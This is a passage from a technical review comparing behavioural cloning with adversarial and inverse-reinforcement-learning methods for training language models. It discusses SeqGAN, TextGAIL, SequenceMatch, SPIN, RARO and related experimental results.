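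Varied starting positions should also favour matching. If the world is deterministic and every run starts in the same place, one complete recording can contain everything a cloned policy needs. With many possible starts, some will be missing from the recordings, but a learner that practises from those starts can learn to return to states the expert visited. For this reason, Li and colleagues asked for benchmarks with varied starts and random transitions. The standard tasks have neither, so they don't show much about how large the benefit is.

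In each of these situations, the learner has to act in states where it can't get a usable action from the recordings, and through practice it learns where its actions lead. Practice adds little when the demonstrations are complete, the world is predictable, and the learner is as capable as the expert.

### Implications for text

A language model writing an answer is in some ways like a MuJoCo robot. Its next state is the old text plus the chosen token, and developers normally train it on complete answers, not on every 20th word. Both facts favour cloning and make GAIL's large gains over cloning on thinned data poor evidence that adversarial training would beat SFT.

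In other ways, text is closer to the conditions under which cloning struggled. Every prompt is a different starting state, whereas Hopper always starts in nearly the same position. Human writers, like the people in the door-opening recordings, do different things in the same situation. A small student model may be unable to write like its teacher. An agent that uses tools also faces an environment that can respond unpredictably.

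The bias from run endings is the finding most likely to carry over to language models, because it comes from how rewards add up and not from the physics of robots. A language model decides when to end its answer. If a discriminator gives every token a positive reward, longer answers get more total reward, and if every reward is negative, shorter answers do. A developer can check for this bias by replacing the discriminator with a constant reward, as Kostrikov and colleagues did, and measuring how much the length of the answers changes.

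The scores provide almost no evidence of how well these methods would work on text. A discriminator for Hopper receives 11 numbers describing the robot's position and movement and three describing its action. A discriminator for written answers would have to recognise good writing or correct reasoning, and a model's writing can differ from a human's in many ways that don't affect its quality.

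## Text as a sequence of actions, and the first adversarial text generators

Practice is far easier for a language model than for a robot, because each action appends a token to the text and a training program can generate rollouts with computation alone. The program can also restart the model from any point in any document, whereas FILTER needs a special simulator for this. Practice gets harder once the model calls tools or talks to people, because the program can't compute their replies.

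A text generator can practice easily, but finding good text is still hard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and hardly any of them make sense. Knowing the dynamics also helps less than it does in Mimic-MD, which gains by replaying the expert's actions in a world that responds differently each time, whereas replaying a document's tokens only reproduces the document.

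### The same target as maximum likelihood

A car can reach the same junction by many roads, so its position at the last step doesn't reveal its route. A text contains its whole history. The chance of being in a given state at the end is the chance of having written exactly that text, so matching the expert's occupancy at the last step means matching its distribution over whole texts. The earlier steps then match too, because the probability of any opening is the sum of the probabilities of the texts that begin with it. Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, write the occupancy for a text s of n tokens followed by a token x as

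ρ(s, x) = (1 − γ) γⁿ × (probability of writing s and then x),

where γ is the discount factor.

Cloning with log loss has the same target as distribution matching, so the two give the same result if the model can represent the expert and data are unlimited. Otherwise, the result depends on which divergence the method minimises and on whether training includes the model's own text.

Two of these divergences are versions of the KL divergence. The forward KL averages log(expert's probability / learner's probability) over the expert's texts, and cloning minimises it. The reverse KL averages log(learner's probability / expert's probability) over the learner's texts. (Papers disagree about which to call "reverse".)

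Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the forward KL between the two occupancies into a term for the visited states and the usual log loss. They conclude that inverse RL matches the expert's states as well as its actions. For text, the extra term adds little, because a state is just the list of earlier actions. Adding up the terms gives

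forward KL between occupancies = Σ γⁱ × (forward KL for token i, averaged over the expert's texts),

with i counted from zero. This is cloning's loss with more weight on the early tokens. Any larger change has to come from a different divergence or an added penalty.

### Three answers and two students

Suppose people ask an expert how to get to the station. The expert recommends the bus and walking equally often and makes a mistake in 1% of answers. The training program has to choose between two imperfect students.

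| Answer | Expert | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the bus" | 49.5% | 35% | 98% |
| "Go on foot" | 49.5% | 35% | 1% |
| "Take the foot" | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| Forward KL from the expert | – | 0.31 | 1.59 |
| Reverse KL from the expert | – | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Minimizing the forward KL selects the broad student. The narrow student almost never writes "Go on foot", and that answer alone adds 0.495 × log(0.495/0.01) = 1.93 to its KL, though other terms offset part of this. The broad student's nonsense raises its KL only indirectly, by leaving less probability for the good answers.

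The reverse KL selects the narrow student because the broad student writes nonsense 30 times as often as the expert, which adds 0.30 × log 30 = 1.02 to its divergence. A traveller who wants one usable answer would also prefer the narrow student, but someone collecting varied examples would not.

Adversarial training doesn't always favour narrow models. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL's discriminator estimates, selects the broad student here, by 0.10 to 0.19.

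### Wrong tokens stay in the text

Once a student has written "Take the foot", those words stay in the text, so the student can't steer back the way a drifting car can. Cundy and Ermon point out that a wrong token may have no natural continuation, so a model may be unable to return to the expert's distribution even if training rewards it for doing so.

In their example, a text with one wrong token can never again match any of the expert's texts, so exact occupancy matching has the same problem as in the cliff walk. The true reward may penalise the error less, because a reader can overlook a slip and the model can correct it by writing "sorry, I mean the bus". Training can encourage such corrections only if the discriminator generalises well enough to score the corrected text above the uncorrected one. A discriminator that recognises only exact copies of expert texts would reject both. Cundy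 and Ermon also give the model a backspace action, so that it can delete the wrong token instead.

A language model trains on human text but generates from its own text. Language researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and the first adversarial text generators tried to remove it.

### SeqGAN

Adversarial networks for images send the discriminator's gradient back through the pixels, so the generator learns to make a pixel slightly darker if this makes the image look more realistic. Tokens are discrete, so the generator can't make a similarly small change to the word "bus". *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by treating the generator as a policy and the discriminator's score as its reward.

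1. Train a recurrent network on real text by cloning.
2. Train a discriminator to distinguish complete real texts from generated ones.
3. Generate a text. At each token, let the generator complete the text several times from that point, and average the discriminator's scores for the completions.
4. Make tokens with higher averages more likely, using a basic policy-gradient method called REINFORCE.
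5. Retrain the discriminator on newly generated text, and repeat from step 3.

The completions in step 3 estimate how much each token contributes to the final score, including its effect on later tokens. They also take a lot of computation. With ten completions per position, a 20-token text requires generating about 1,900 extra tokens, and a 1,000-token text requires about 5 million.

To test the method, Yu and colleagues used a network with random weights as the expert and trained on 10,000 of its sequences, each 20 tokens long. They scored the generated sequences by their average negative log probability under the expert, so lower was better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and cloning 9.04. They also asked 70 specialists in Chinese poetry to judge whether poems were written by humans or machines. On average, the specialists judged 60% of the real poems to be human, compared with 54% of SeqGAN's and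 42% of the cloned model's. This was encouraging, but the test used only 20 poems from each source, each 20 characters long.

Yu and colleagues justified averaging their score over the generator's texts rather than the expert's by arguing that people judge a generator by reading what it writes. However, the score leaves out the part of the reverse KL that rewards variety. In the station example, a student that always writes "Take the bus" scores 0.70, which is better than the expert's 0.74 (lower is better).

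Among the variants that followed, RankGAN used a ranking signal, TextGAN matched moments, and LeakGAN gave the generator access to the discriminator's internal features. Other researchers replaced the computationally intensive completions with a discriminator that gives a score after every token, although it must then judge unfinished sentences.

### Temperature and the case for cloning

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that simply lowering the sampling temperature could produce the same apparent gains. The temperature, α, divides the model's score for each token before the scores are converted into probabilities. Setting α = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while α = 0.5 turns a 60–40 choice between two tokens into 69–31, so the output is more predictable and usually reads better.

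On SeqGAN's artificial task, where lower scores are better, their cloned model scored 9.40 at α = 1, worse than SeqGAN's 8.74 and LeakGAN's 7.04. It scored 5.50 at α = 0.4. At α = 0.001 it got the best score of all, 4.58, by writing almost the same sequence every time. Since a model can score well this way, a good score on this task can't establish that adversarial training works.

They therefore compared the models on quality and diversity at different temperatures. One measure of quality was BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in a generated text also occur in real text. Self-BLEU compares generated texts with one another, so a high value means little variety. The table gives the scores for five-word sequences on a standard collection of news sentences.

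| Source of text | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Cloning, α = 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Cloning beats LeakGAN and TextGAN on both measures. Its samples are less varied than SeqGAN's at this temperature, but when Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature, cloning gave better quality than the adversarial models at any given level of diversity. Poor reimplementation is unlikely to explain this result, because the SeqGAN and LeakGAN scores in the temperature comparison came from *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a paper co-written by the researchers who developed both methods.

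Caccia and colleagues also built their own adversarial generator, which combined the best features of earlier ones. They tried 300 configurations of it and only a sixth as many for cloning, but cloning still performed better. The best adversarial configurations used long pre-training by cloning and very small learning rates, so they probably stayed close to the cloned model. The variety of the output dropped sharply when adversarial training began, which could make a generator look better on tests that measure only quality.

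They concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulty of adversarial training. This is fair for these tasks, but the news sentences were at most 50 tokens long, which gave errors few steps in which to compound. The result is better evidence about the early remedies than about the size of the problem in long texts.

Two other teams reached similar conclusions with different measures. In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) showed that BLEU can miss a loss of meaning. They searched up to 100 configurations of each model and retrained the best one seven times, because a single lucky run could be misleading. The cloned model did at least as well as every adversarial one, and adversarial training consistently hurt performance in their searches.

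*Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) measured how well the generators predicted real text, in bits per character, where lower is better. SeqGAN scored 1.85 after its initial cloning and 1.99 after adversarial training, while the best language models scored about 1.2. This result is weaker evidence against adversarial training, because the test gives the model the correct preceding text at every step and so can't detect an improvement in how the model continues its own text.

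### Training without cloning

Initial cloning was useful because a randomly initialised generator almost never produces a recognisable sentence, so it can learn nothing from a discriminator that judges whole texts. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for cloning. Its model, ScratchGAN, received a reward of 2D − 1 after every token, where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the text so far is real. The generator had a useful signal from early in training because the beginning of a text can look plausible even if the rest doesn't. Very large batches reduced the noise in the gradient, and regularisation kept the discriminator from memorising the training data.

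ScratchGAN's training did not collapse in any of 50 repeated runs. Its Fréchet distance on the news sentences was 0.015, compared with 0.084 for an earlier design without initial cloning. This measure converts real and generated sentences into vectors and compares the means and spreads of the two sets, so lower is better. ScratchGAN also scored slightly better than a cloned model, but the cloned model had better local grammar and more varied samples.

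Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, was 154 for ScratchGAN and 42 for cloning. The comparison is biased towards cloning, which minimises perplexity directly. But a gap this large suggests that ScratchGAN gave very low probability to many things people write.

An identity in the paper, taken from MaliGAN, helps to explain why. REINFORCE trains on the average of R ∇log p over the learner's texts, where p is the learner's probability for a text and R is its reward. If R is the expert's probability p_E divided by p, the learner's probability cancels:

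E_learner[(p_E/p) ∇log p] = E_expert[∇log p].

The right-hand side is cloning's gradient, so cloning is equivalent to RL with the reward p_E/p, which has no upper limit. This reward is 1,000 for a text the expert writes 1,000 times as often as the learner, while ScratchGAN's reward with an ideal discriminator is 0.998. Cloning therefore pushes the learner much harder to include everything the expert writes.

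ScratchGAN also had a version of the run-length problem from simulated control. Its sentences matched the lengths of real ones only after de Masson d'Autume and colleagues gave the discriminator each token's position.

*Collaborative Training of GANs in Continuous and Discrete Spaces for Text Generation* (2020) again reports an advantage for adversarial training, with better scores than cloning on BLEU and on a reversed version of BLEU that measures coverage of real text. Both metrics count matching word sequences, so they can reward text that makes little sense. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had already shown that a simple model based on five-word sequences had almost the same BLEU score as real news, although its text was very poor.

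### TextGAIL and pretrained models

Early text discriminators had to learn language and judge it at the same time. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) started from pretrained models instead, with GPT-2 (117 million parameters) as the generator and RoBERTa (125 million) as the discriminator. The discriminator takes a human text and a generated text for the same prompt and estimates which is more realistic.

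TextGAIL treats the prompt as the state and the entire answer as a single action, so every token in an answer receives the same credit. GAIL would instead match occupancy token by token. Wu and colleagues updated the generator with PPO, an RL algorithm that limits the size of each change. At the start of training, 30% of the texts in each update were human-written and had a fixed reward of 2, and this share fell over time. The fixed reward resembles SQIL's, and Wu and colleagues describe its effect as similar to adding a cloning loss.

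They compared TextGAIL with the same GPT-2 model trained by cloning. Five people judged each of 100 pairs of texts per task.

| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| News sentences, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Sentence using three given words | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| Ending for a short story | 60.5% | 23.4% |

The last two differences are too large to be chance, and TextGAIL also did better on those tasks in automatic tests across a range of temperatures. This result was stronger than SeqGAN's because the evaluation addressed Caccia and colleagues' criticism. But it doesn't show that TextGAIL reduced compounding error. The sentences and story endings averaged about 11 words, and TextGAIL had no benefit on the news sentences, which averaged 27. If compounding were the main problem, the advantage should have grown with length.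 Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator gave worse feedback on longer texts.

Their other tests show how much the method depended on PPO, the human texts and pretraining. On the three-word task, perplexity was 14.9 for the full method, 111 without PPO and 133 without the human texts. Simply putting a pretrained model into SeqGAN gave 140, and training diverged. Initialising the discriminator randomly raised perplexity only to 16.9, but that discriminator learned much less about the task. The pretrained discriminator chose the sensible ending of a story 79.1% of the time, while the randomly initialised one did so 51.2% of the time, close to chance. GPT-2 trained by cloning scored 69.6% when its choice was the ending to which it assigned the higher probability.

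Pretraining made a bigger difference than the choice between adversarial training and cloning. On captions and news, both versions of GPT-2 performed far better than the earlier adversarial generators. Pretraining also made cloning much more competitive, since the cloned model no longer had to learn language from the task's training examples alone.

Later researchers have used larger models, and some, including Cundy and Ermon, have removed the adversarial game. Wulfmeier and colleagues ran GAIL on the pretrained T5 and PaLM 2 models, but to keep training stable they still started from cloned models and kept log loss in the objective. More recent adversarial methods make greater use of language models as discriminators.

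## Language-model experiments with inverse RL on fixed data

IQ-Learn replaces the discriminator of adversarial methods with a single Q-function, and its offline version needs no newly generated text. A language model's logits, the scores that a softmax turns into next-token probabilities, are already close to a Q-function. Several teams have therefore adapted IQ-Learn and related methods to language models, using the same stored demonstrations as SFT, and most report better results than SFT. The improvement needs explaining, because the demonstrations are the only information about the expert that either approach uses.

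### SequenceMatch

Cundy and Ermon's method, SequenceMatch, applies the online version of IQ-Learn to text. It minimises a χ² divergence between the expert's occupancy, ρ_E, and an equal mixture of the expert's and the learner's:

½ Σ (ρ_E − ρ)² / (ρ_E + ρ).

Where the expert never goes, ρ_E is zero and the term equals ρ/2, so text that only the learner writes adds to the loss in proportion to how often the learner writes it. In the earlier example of directions to the station, this divergence still favors the broad student, which scores 0.16 while the narrow student scores 0.31. But the narrow student's loss is only about twice the broad student's, compared with five times under cloning's loss.

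The model also has to learn when to use its backspace action. Expert texts contain no backspaces, so the training program inserts random wrong tokens into some of them and follows each with a backspace. Generating a backspace adds almost no computation, because the model has stored its intermediate results for the earlier tokens and can reuse them.

Training works as follows.

1. Train the model by cloning on the demonstrations, including the inserted errors.
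2. At intervals, generate texts with the current model and add them to a replay buffer, discarding the oldest.
3. Take gradient steps on batches of expert texts and buffered texts, using a weighted sum of log loss and the IQ-Learn objective. Over the first 2,000 steps, reduce the weight on log loss from 100% to 20%.

Training uses each generated text for about eight updates. Reusing old text is valid for the value terms in IQ-Learn's objective because their average is the same under any policy. The mixture divergence adds a penalty that should be computed on the current model's text, so reusing old text only approximates it. A training step took about five times as long as a cloning step with texts of 1,024 tokens, and less than twice as long with short arithmetic answers.

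Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on web pages and had it write 256-token continuations of unseen pages. They scored the continuations with MAUVE, which measures how closely the distribution of generated text resembles that of real text, with a maximum score of 1.

| Training | MAUVE (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.85 | 6.99 |
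| Cloning with backspace | 0.84 | 7.02 |
| Cloning with a penalty on repetition | 0.89 | 7.10 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 | 7.13 |

Backspace alone did not help, so the improvement required the new objective. However, a simple penalty on repeated phrases did almost as well, and the margin of error on each MAUVE score is 0.02 or 0.03. These margins may be too small because they come from repeated sampling rather than repeated training.

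The arithmetic experiment tested recovery more directly. After training on 5,000 questions about adding and subtracting in bases other than ten, SequenceMatch answered 85–90% of test questions correctly, more than cloning with or without backspace. The advantage was small when the training data contained no inserted errors. When Cundy and Ermon started four answers with wrong digits, the model deleted the digits every time and then got three of the four answers right. Occupancy matching is supposed to produce this kind of recovery, although the demonstrations had already shown the model how to delete similar errors. The Jensen–Shannon divergence made training less stable, and accuracy with it was only 60%.

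### Log loss with a penalty

Wulfmeier and colleagues dispense with both backspace and generated text. They rewrite IQ-Learn's offline loss for a recorded token as

−log π(a|s) + λ(V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′))²,

where the logits serve as the Q-values that determine V. The second part is IQ-Learn's penalty on large implied rewards, also called a temporal-difference term because it compares the values of successive states.

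Suppose γ is 1, the value after the last token is zero, and the model gives the three recorded tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The penalty is then zero only if V is 0.92 before the first token, 0.22 before the second and 0 before the third. Each value is the total log loss on the remaining tokens, so the logits have to encode how predictable the rest of the answer is as well as which token comes next. Cloning leaves V undetermined, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

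The weight λ sets how much this consistency counts relative to next-token prediction, and λ = 0 gives ordinary cloning. On a large English-to-German translation data set, cloning scored 32.3 BLEU, while every weight from 0.05 to 1 scored between 33.7 and 35.7. The weight that did best on separate development data, 0.5, scored 34.6. Including the penalty evidently mattered more than its exact weight. Cloning was overfitting on this task, which may be why even a light penalty helped.

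Wulfmeier and colleagues also fine-tuned T5 models, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, to summarise news articles and solve school maths problems from GSM8K. They used a small PaLM 2 model for translation, maths and summaries of Reddit posts. The penalised loss improved task scores slightly, most clearly in maths, and made the outputs noticeably more varied. The researchers compared quality and variety together and, for PaLM 2, at several sampling temperatures, as Caccia and colleagues had recommended. Cloning did equally well over part of the range where scores were low. Adding an entropy bonus to cloning worked less well than the penalised loss, because a large bonus sharply reduced accuracy.

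The gains were larger on data sets with longer answers, as expected if errors compound, but those data sets also contain different tasks, so length may not be the cause. The gains were also larger with less data. On the smallest sets of news articles, cloning got worse as training continued, while the penalised model didn't. Since the offline loss never includes the model's own text, reduced overfitting is a more likely explanation for the gains than better recovery from mistakes.

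Mixing in some generated text barely changed the smallest T5's accuracy in maths, though it made the answers more varied. Accuracy probably changed little because the model couldn't go back and delete its mistakes. Wulfmeier and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulated maze. When an agent could return to its route after a wrong move, the online method's success rate was more than 11% higher than the offline method's. When it couldn't return, the difference was within the margin of error.

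GAIL was harder to use on the same tasks and very difficult to stabilise with PaLM 2. The bias from run endings also appeared here. With positive rewards, summaries often ran to the maximum length and got worse. Adding log loss to the objective reduced this problem. On the smallest T5, an update took 189 milliseconds for cloning, 196 for the offline method and 451 for GAIL, not counting the time GAIL needs to generate text.

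### The reward inside a cloned model

If λ = 0 turns inverse Q-learning into cloning, cloning is itself a form of inverse Q-learning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove this and conclude that SFT learns a reward for every token. They assume that γ is 1, that each token simply extends the text, and that nothing penalises large rewards. IQ-Learn's objective for a recorded answer is then

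Σ (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})) − V(s₀) = Σ (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)) = Σ log π(a_t|s_t).

The first equality regroups the values and uses that V is zero after the last token. The result is the negative of the log loss, so maximising IQ-Learn's objective is the same as SFT.

The equivalence is correct, but it does little to identify which reward SFT has learned. Without a penalty, V can take any values, and every reward of the form log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′) explains the model equally well. AIRL handles this ambiguity with its h terms. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in a learned reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy's occupancy. That theorem assumes a penalty that curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic, but the equivalence with SFT assumes no penalty, so the theorem doesn't cover the reward they extract.

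The simplest choice of reward is log π, the cloned model's log probability. The policy that maximises this reward plus entropy is the cloned model itself. Without the entropy bonus, RL pushes the model towards its own most probable answers, much as a lower temperature does. It also favours short answers, because each token adds a log probability of zero or less.

Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

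reward = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

A token earns a positive reward if the second half of SFT made it more probable. RL on this reward moves the model further in the direction SFT was already taking it. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a multiplier in a correct maths solution from 1.2 to 2.2, and the reward dropped at the altered digit.

The experiments tested the method on four pretrained models with 100,000 demonstrations. After SFT, each model generated new answers to the same prompts and was trained on the rewards with REINFORCE. GPT-4o then compared the resulting model's answers with those of the SFT model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the REINFORCE-trained model won on AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, with ties counting as half a win.

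| Model | With the halfway checkpoint | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3 | 46.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.0 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7 | 50.6 |

Across this and two other collections, the full method won 55–67% of comparisons and the version without the checkpoint won 40–51%. So the cloned model's own log probabilities were no use as a reward, and the improvement came from comparing checkpoints. The method still needs fresh rollouts, so only the reward comes from stored data.

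### Rewards from a before-and-after comparison

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, arrived at a similar reward while trying to avoid adversarial training. They used demonstrations from GPT-4 to train two much smaller models, GPT-2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. A discriminator can tell GPT-4's answers from a small model's by their formatting or by verbs GPT-4 uses often, and a policy trained on its scores would learn to copy these features instead of giving better answers.

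Sun and van der Schaar instead trained the discriminator to separate the SFT model's answers from those the same model gave before SFT. The two sets share most of their quirks, so they differ mainly in what the model learned from the demonstrations. The ideal score for this task is log π_SFT − log π_initial for the whole answer. This is Li and colleagues' reward with an earlier checkpoint, although Sun and van der Schaar estimate it with a separate classifier.

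They sampled several answers to each prompt from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward, without training a policy on that reward. GPT-4 compared the selected answers with the SFT model's ordinary ones. On helpfulness, using Gemma, the selected answers won 93% of comparisons and lost 3%. On harmlessness, using GPT-2, they won 68% and lost 18%. They were competitive with answers selected by a reward model trained on human preferences, winning 32% and losing 38% on helpfulness, and winning 42% and losing 23% on harmlessness. In a separate test scored by public reward models, the before-and-after discriminator did better than discriminators trained directly on the demonstrations.

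The size of the helpfulness result should be interpreted with some caution, because GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, and it may prefer text that resembles its own. Selection also increases the computation needed to use the model, since it must generate several answers for each prompt.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use the demonstrations directly but do without a separate discriminator. In each round of their method, SPIN, the previous version of the model answers the prompts in the SFT data. The new version then trains to tell the stored answers from the generated ones, using its own probabilities as the score. Let z be log(π_new/π_old) for the stored answer and z′ the same quantity for the generated one. Up to a scaling constant, the loss is

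log(1 + exp(−(z − z′))).

This is the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. SPIN labels every stored answer as the better one in its pair.

Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT. Its average score on a public collection of benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, and its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.9 to 6.8. More SFT on the same data did not raise the scores and sometimes lowered them. Li and colleagues later found a smaller gain on other models, with SPIN beating SFT in 51–59% of comparisons.

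It is not obvious why the generated answers should help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that if the loss were z′ − z and the answers always came from the current model, SPIN's average gradient would equal SFT's. The generated answers contribute the average of ∇log π over the model's own text, which is zero because the probabilities of all texts always add to 1.

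Chen and colleagues use the logarithmic loss because the linear one can push the scores of old answers down without limit. Even with this loss, z and z′ are both zero at the start of a round, so every pair has the same weight and the first step is, on average, an SFT step of half the size. The two methods differ only later in the round, when the generated answers are slightly out of date and the loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well. Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of answers the model has already learned. Some of SPIN's advantage may therefore come from avoiding overfitting, which would fit the finding that further SFT did not help.

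### When judging is easier than generating

The same puzzle arises for any method that learns a reward and then trains a policy on it. A reward model can't contain more information about the expert than the data it was trained on, and the learner's own samples add none. Swamy and colleagues formalise this for preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers. They prove that learning a reward and then running RL with an entropy bonus gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the data directly, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions and optimisation is exact.

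In practice, however, the two-stage method usually works better. The usual explanation, that interaction teaches the learner to recover from its mistakes, doesn't easily apply to a language model that can't delete what it has written. Swamy and colleagues propose that on many tasks, judging an answer is easier to learn than producing one. For example, you can check a completed sudoku with a few rules, which is much less work than filling one in. If a simple judge can explain the data, the learner only has to consider policies that are best according to some simple judge.

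Suppose there are a million candidate policies but only 100 simple judges, each with one best policy. In the earlier bounds for cloning, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That logarithm is 13.8 for a million candidates and 4.6 for 100, so by these bounds, choosing among the judges would take about a third as many demonstrations as choosing among all the policies. RL then finds the chosen judge's best policy, which takes computation but no more data. This gain depends on the added assumption that the expert's behaviour is best under some simple judge. If that assumption is false, the search may exclude the right policy.

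Swamy and colleagues tested the idea that judging is easier than generating against other explanations by training Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts from human preferences. The reward model and the directly trained policy started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same data, and the reward model had only one extra layer. They used DPO as the optimiser in both cases, so different optimisers couldn't explain the result. Three other explanations were that RL keeps the policy closer to its starting point, that fresh samples make optimisation easier, and that reward models can learn from a wider range of data. They found evidence against each of these being the whole explanation, though any of them may contribute. They found the least evidence against the idea that judging is easier, which is fairly modest support for it.

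They expect similar arguments to hold for demonstrations, but their experiments used preferences, which contain more information about quality. A preference between two summaries shows which one is worse. Demonstrations include only good answers, so SPIN or a GAIL discriminator has to treat the learner's answers as the bad examples, even when they are good. The simplest reward function that fits such data may detect the expert's style without measuring correctness, as Sun and van der Schaar feared.

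Wulfmeier and colleagues' measurements suggest that this can happen. They tested how well the rewards from their online method, which used some of the model's own text, ranked new answers. For Reddit summaries, the rewards had a rank correlation of 0.64 with word overlap between the generated summary and the reference. For maths, their correlation with whether the final answer was right was only 0.17. Log probabilities from cloning had correlations near zero on both tasks, so the inverse RL rewards did contain information that the log probabilities lacked. But they were much better at detecting resemblance to a reference text than correct reasoning, perhaps because only the final number decides whether a maths answer is right.

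## Language-model experiments with matching on the model's own output

A language-model discriminator can work through a maths problem before judging the answer. This could fix a weakness in Wulfmeier and colleagues' rewards, which identified summaries resembling the reference much more reliably than they identified correct solutions. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 use such discriminators, or match features of the text directly, while training the model on answers it has just written. These experiments follow the theory of reward matching more closely than experiments on stored data do. Most report large gains over SFT, but reduced drift is rarely the most likely reason.

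### A critic that compares two answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) addresses a difficulty in using behavioural cloning to train a model that reasons before it answers. Most demonstrations contain only the answer. To maximise its probability, training would have to add up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many chains to do this. Inverse RL avoids the sum because the model can write any reasoning and the critic scores only the answer.

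Their derivation nevertheless leads back to maximum likelihood. Suppose RL maximises a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from a fixed reference model. The best policy then gives answer a to question q a probability proportional to

π_ref(a|q) × exp(r(a,q)/β).

Substituting this into the log probability of the expert's answers and differentiating with respect to the reward's parameters gives

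(1/β) × (E_expert[∇r] − E_policy[∇r]).

The reward should rise on the expert's answers and fall on the policy's, as in maximum-entropy inverse RL. In theory, the method has the same target as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but it can also train reasoning that does not appear in the demonstrations.

The first version had a critic that judged one answer at a time. As the policy improved, the critic had to guess, so its rewards became noise. The final algorithm, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question. The critic reasons about both, then labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The rewards on the maths tasks were as follows.

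| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that picks correctly between two answers with probability p receives an average reward of p, so it does better to declare a tie when p is below 0.55. If the answers are indistinguishable, p is 0.5, and a tie gives the policy a steady reward of 0.6 instead of 0 or 1 at random. In one training run, the critic eventually declared ties for about 70% of pairs.

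Each round of training has four steps.

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, with reasoning.
2. The critic compares each one with the expert's answer, which determines the policy's reward.
3. The program assembles pairs for training the critic, half from this round and half from a replay buffer of all earlier answers.
4. One shared language model, which plays both roles, trains on both sets of rewards with GRPO, an RL algorithm that favours answers scoring above the average for their question.

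Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5, a family of open models without special training in long reasoning. One task was Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, with demonstrations from GPT-5. Another used DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 maths problems. For poetry, the demonstrations were published poems, and GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the original. On the maths tasks, they also ran RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains on an automatic check of the answer.

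| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poems preferred to the original, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT with added reasoning | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RLVR | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO's lead over SFT is far larger than the margins of error of 1 to 3 points. Those margins account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

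### Better reasoning or less drift

The SFT models learned from answers without reasoning, which probably taught them to answer immediately. SFT made the 7B model slightly worse on DeepMath. The data set includes worked solutions, but Cai and colleagues removed them for every method because RARO is not designed to use them. Training a model on those solutions with SFT would have been a better test of whether cloned reasoning drifts.

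RARO's advantage over SFT on Countdown also depended on the token limit. At 256 tokens RARO scored 33.1%, below SFT's 40.7%. It matched SFT at 512 tokens and reached 51.2% at 1,024. SFT's score was the same at every limit, presumably because the model never used the extra tokens. In one example, the RARO model failed 19 times to combine 19, 11, 48 and 6 correctly before finding 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). This is a form of recovery from error, but the gain doesn't require matching an expert's states, because RLVR did slightly better on the task without any imitation.

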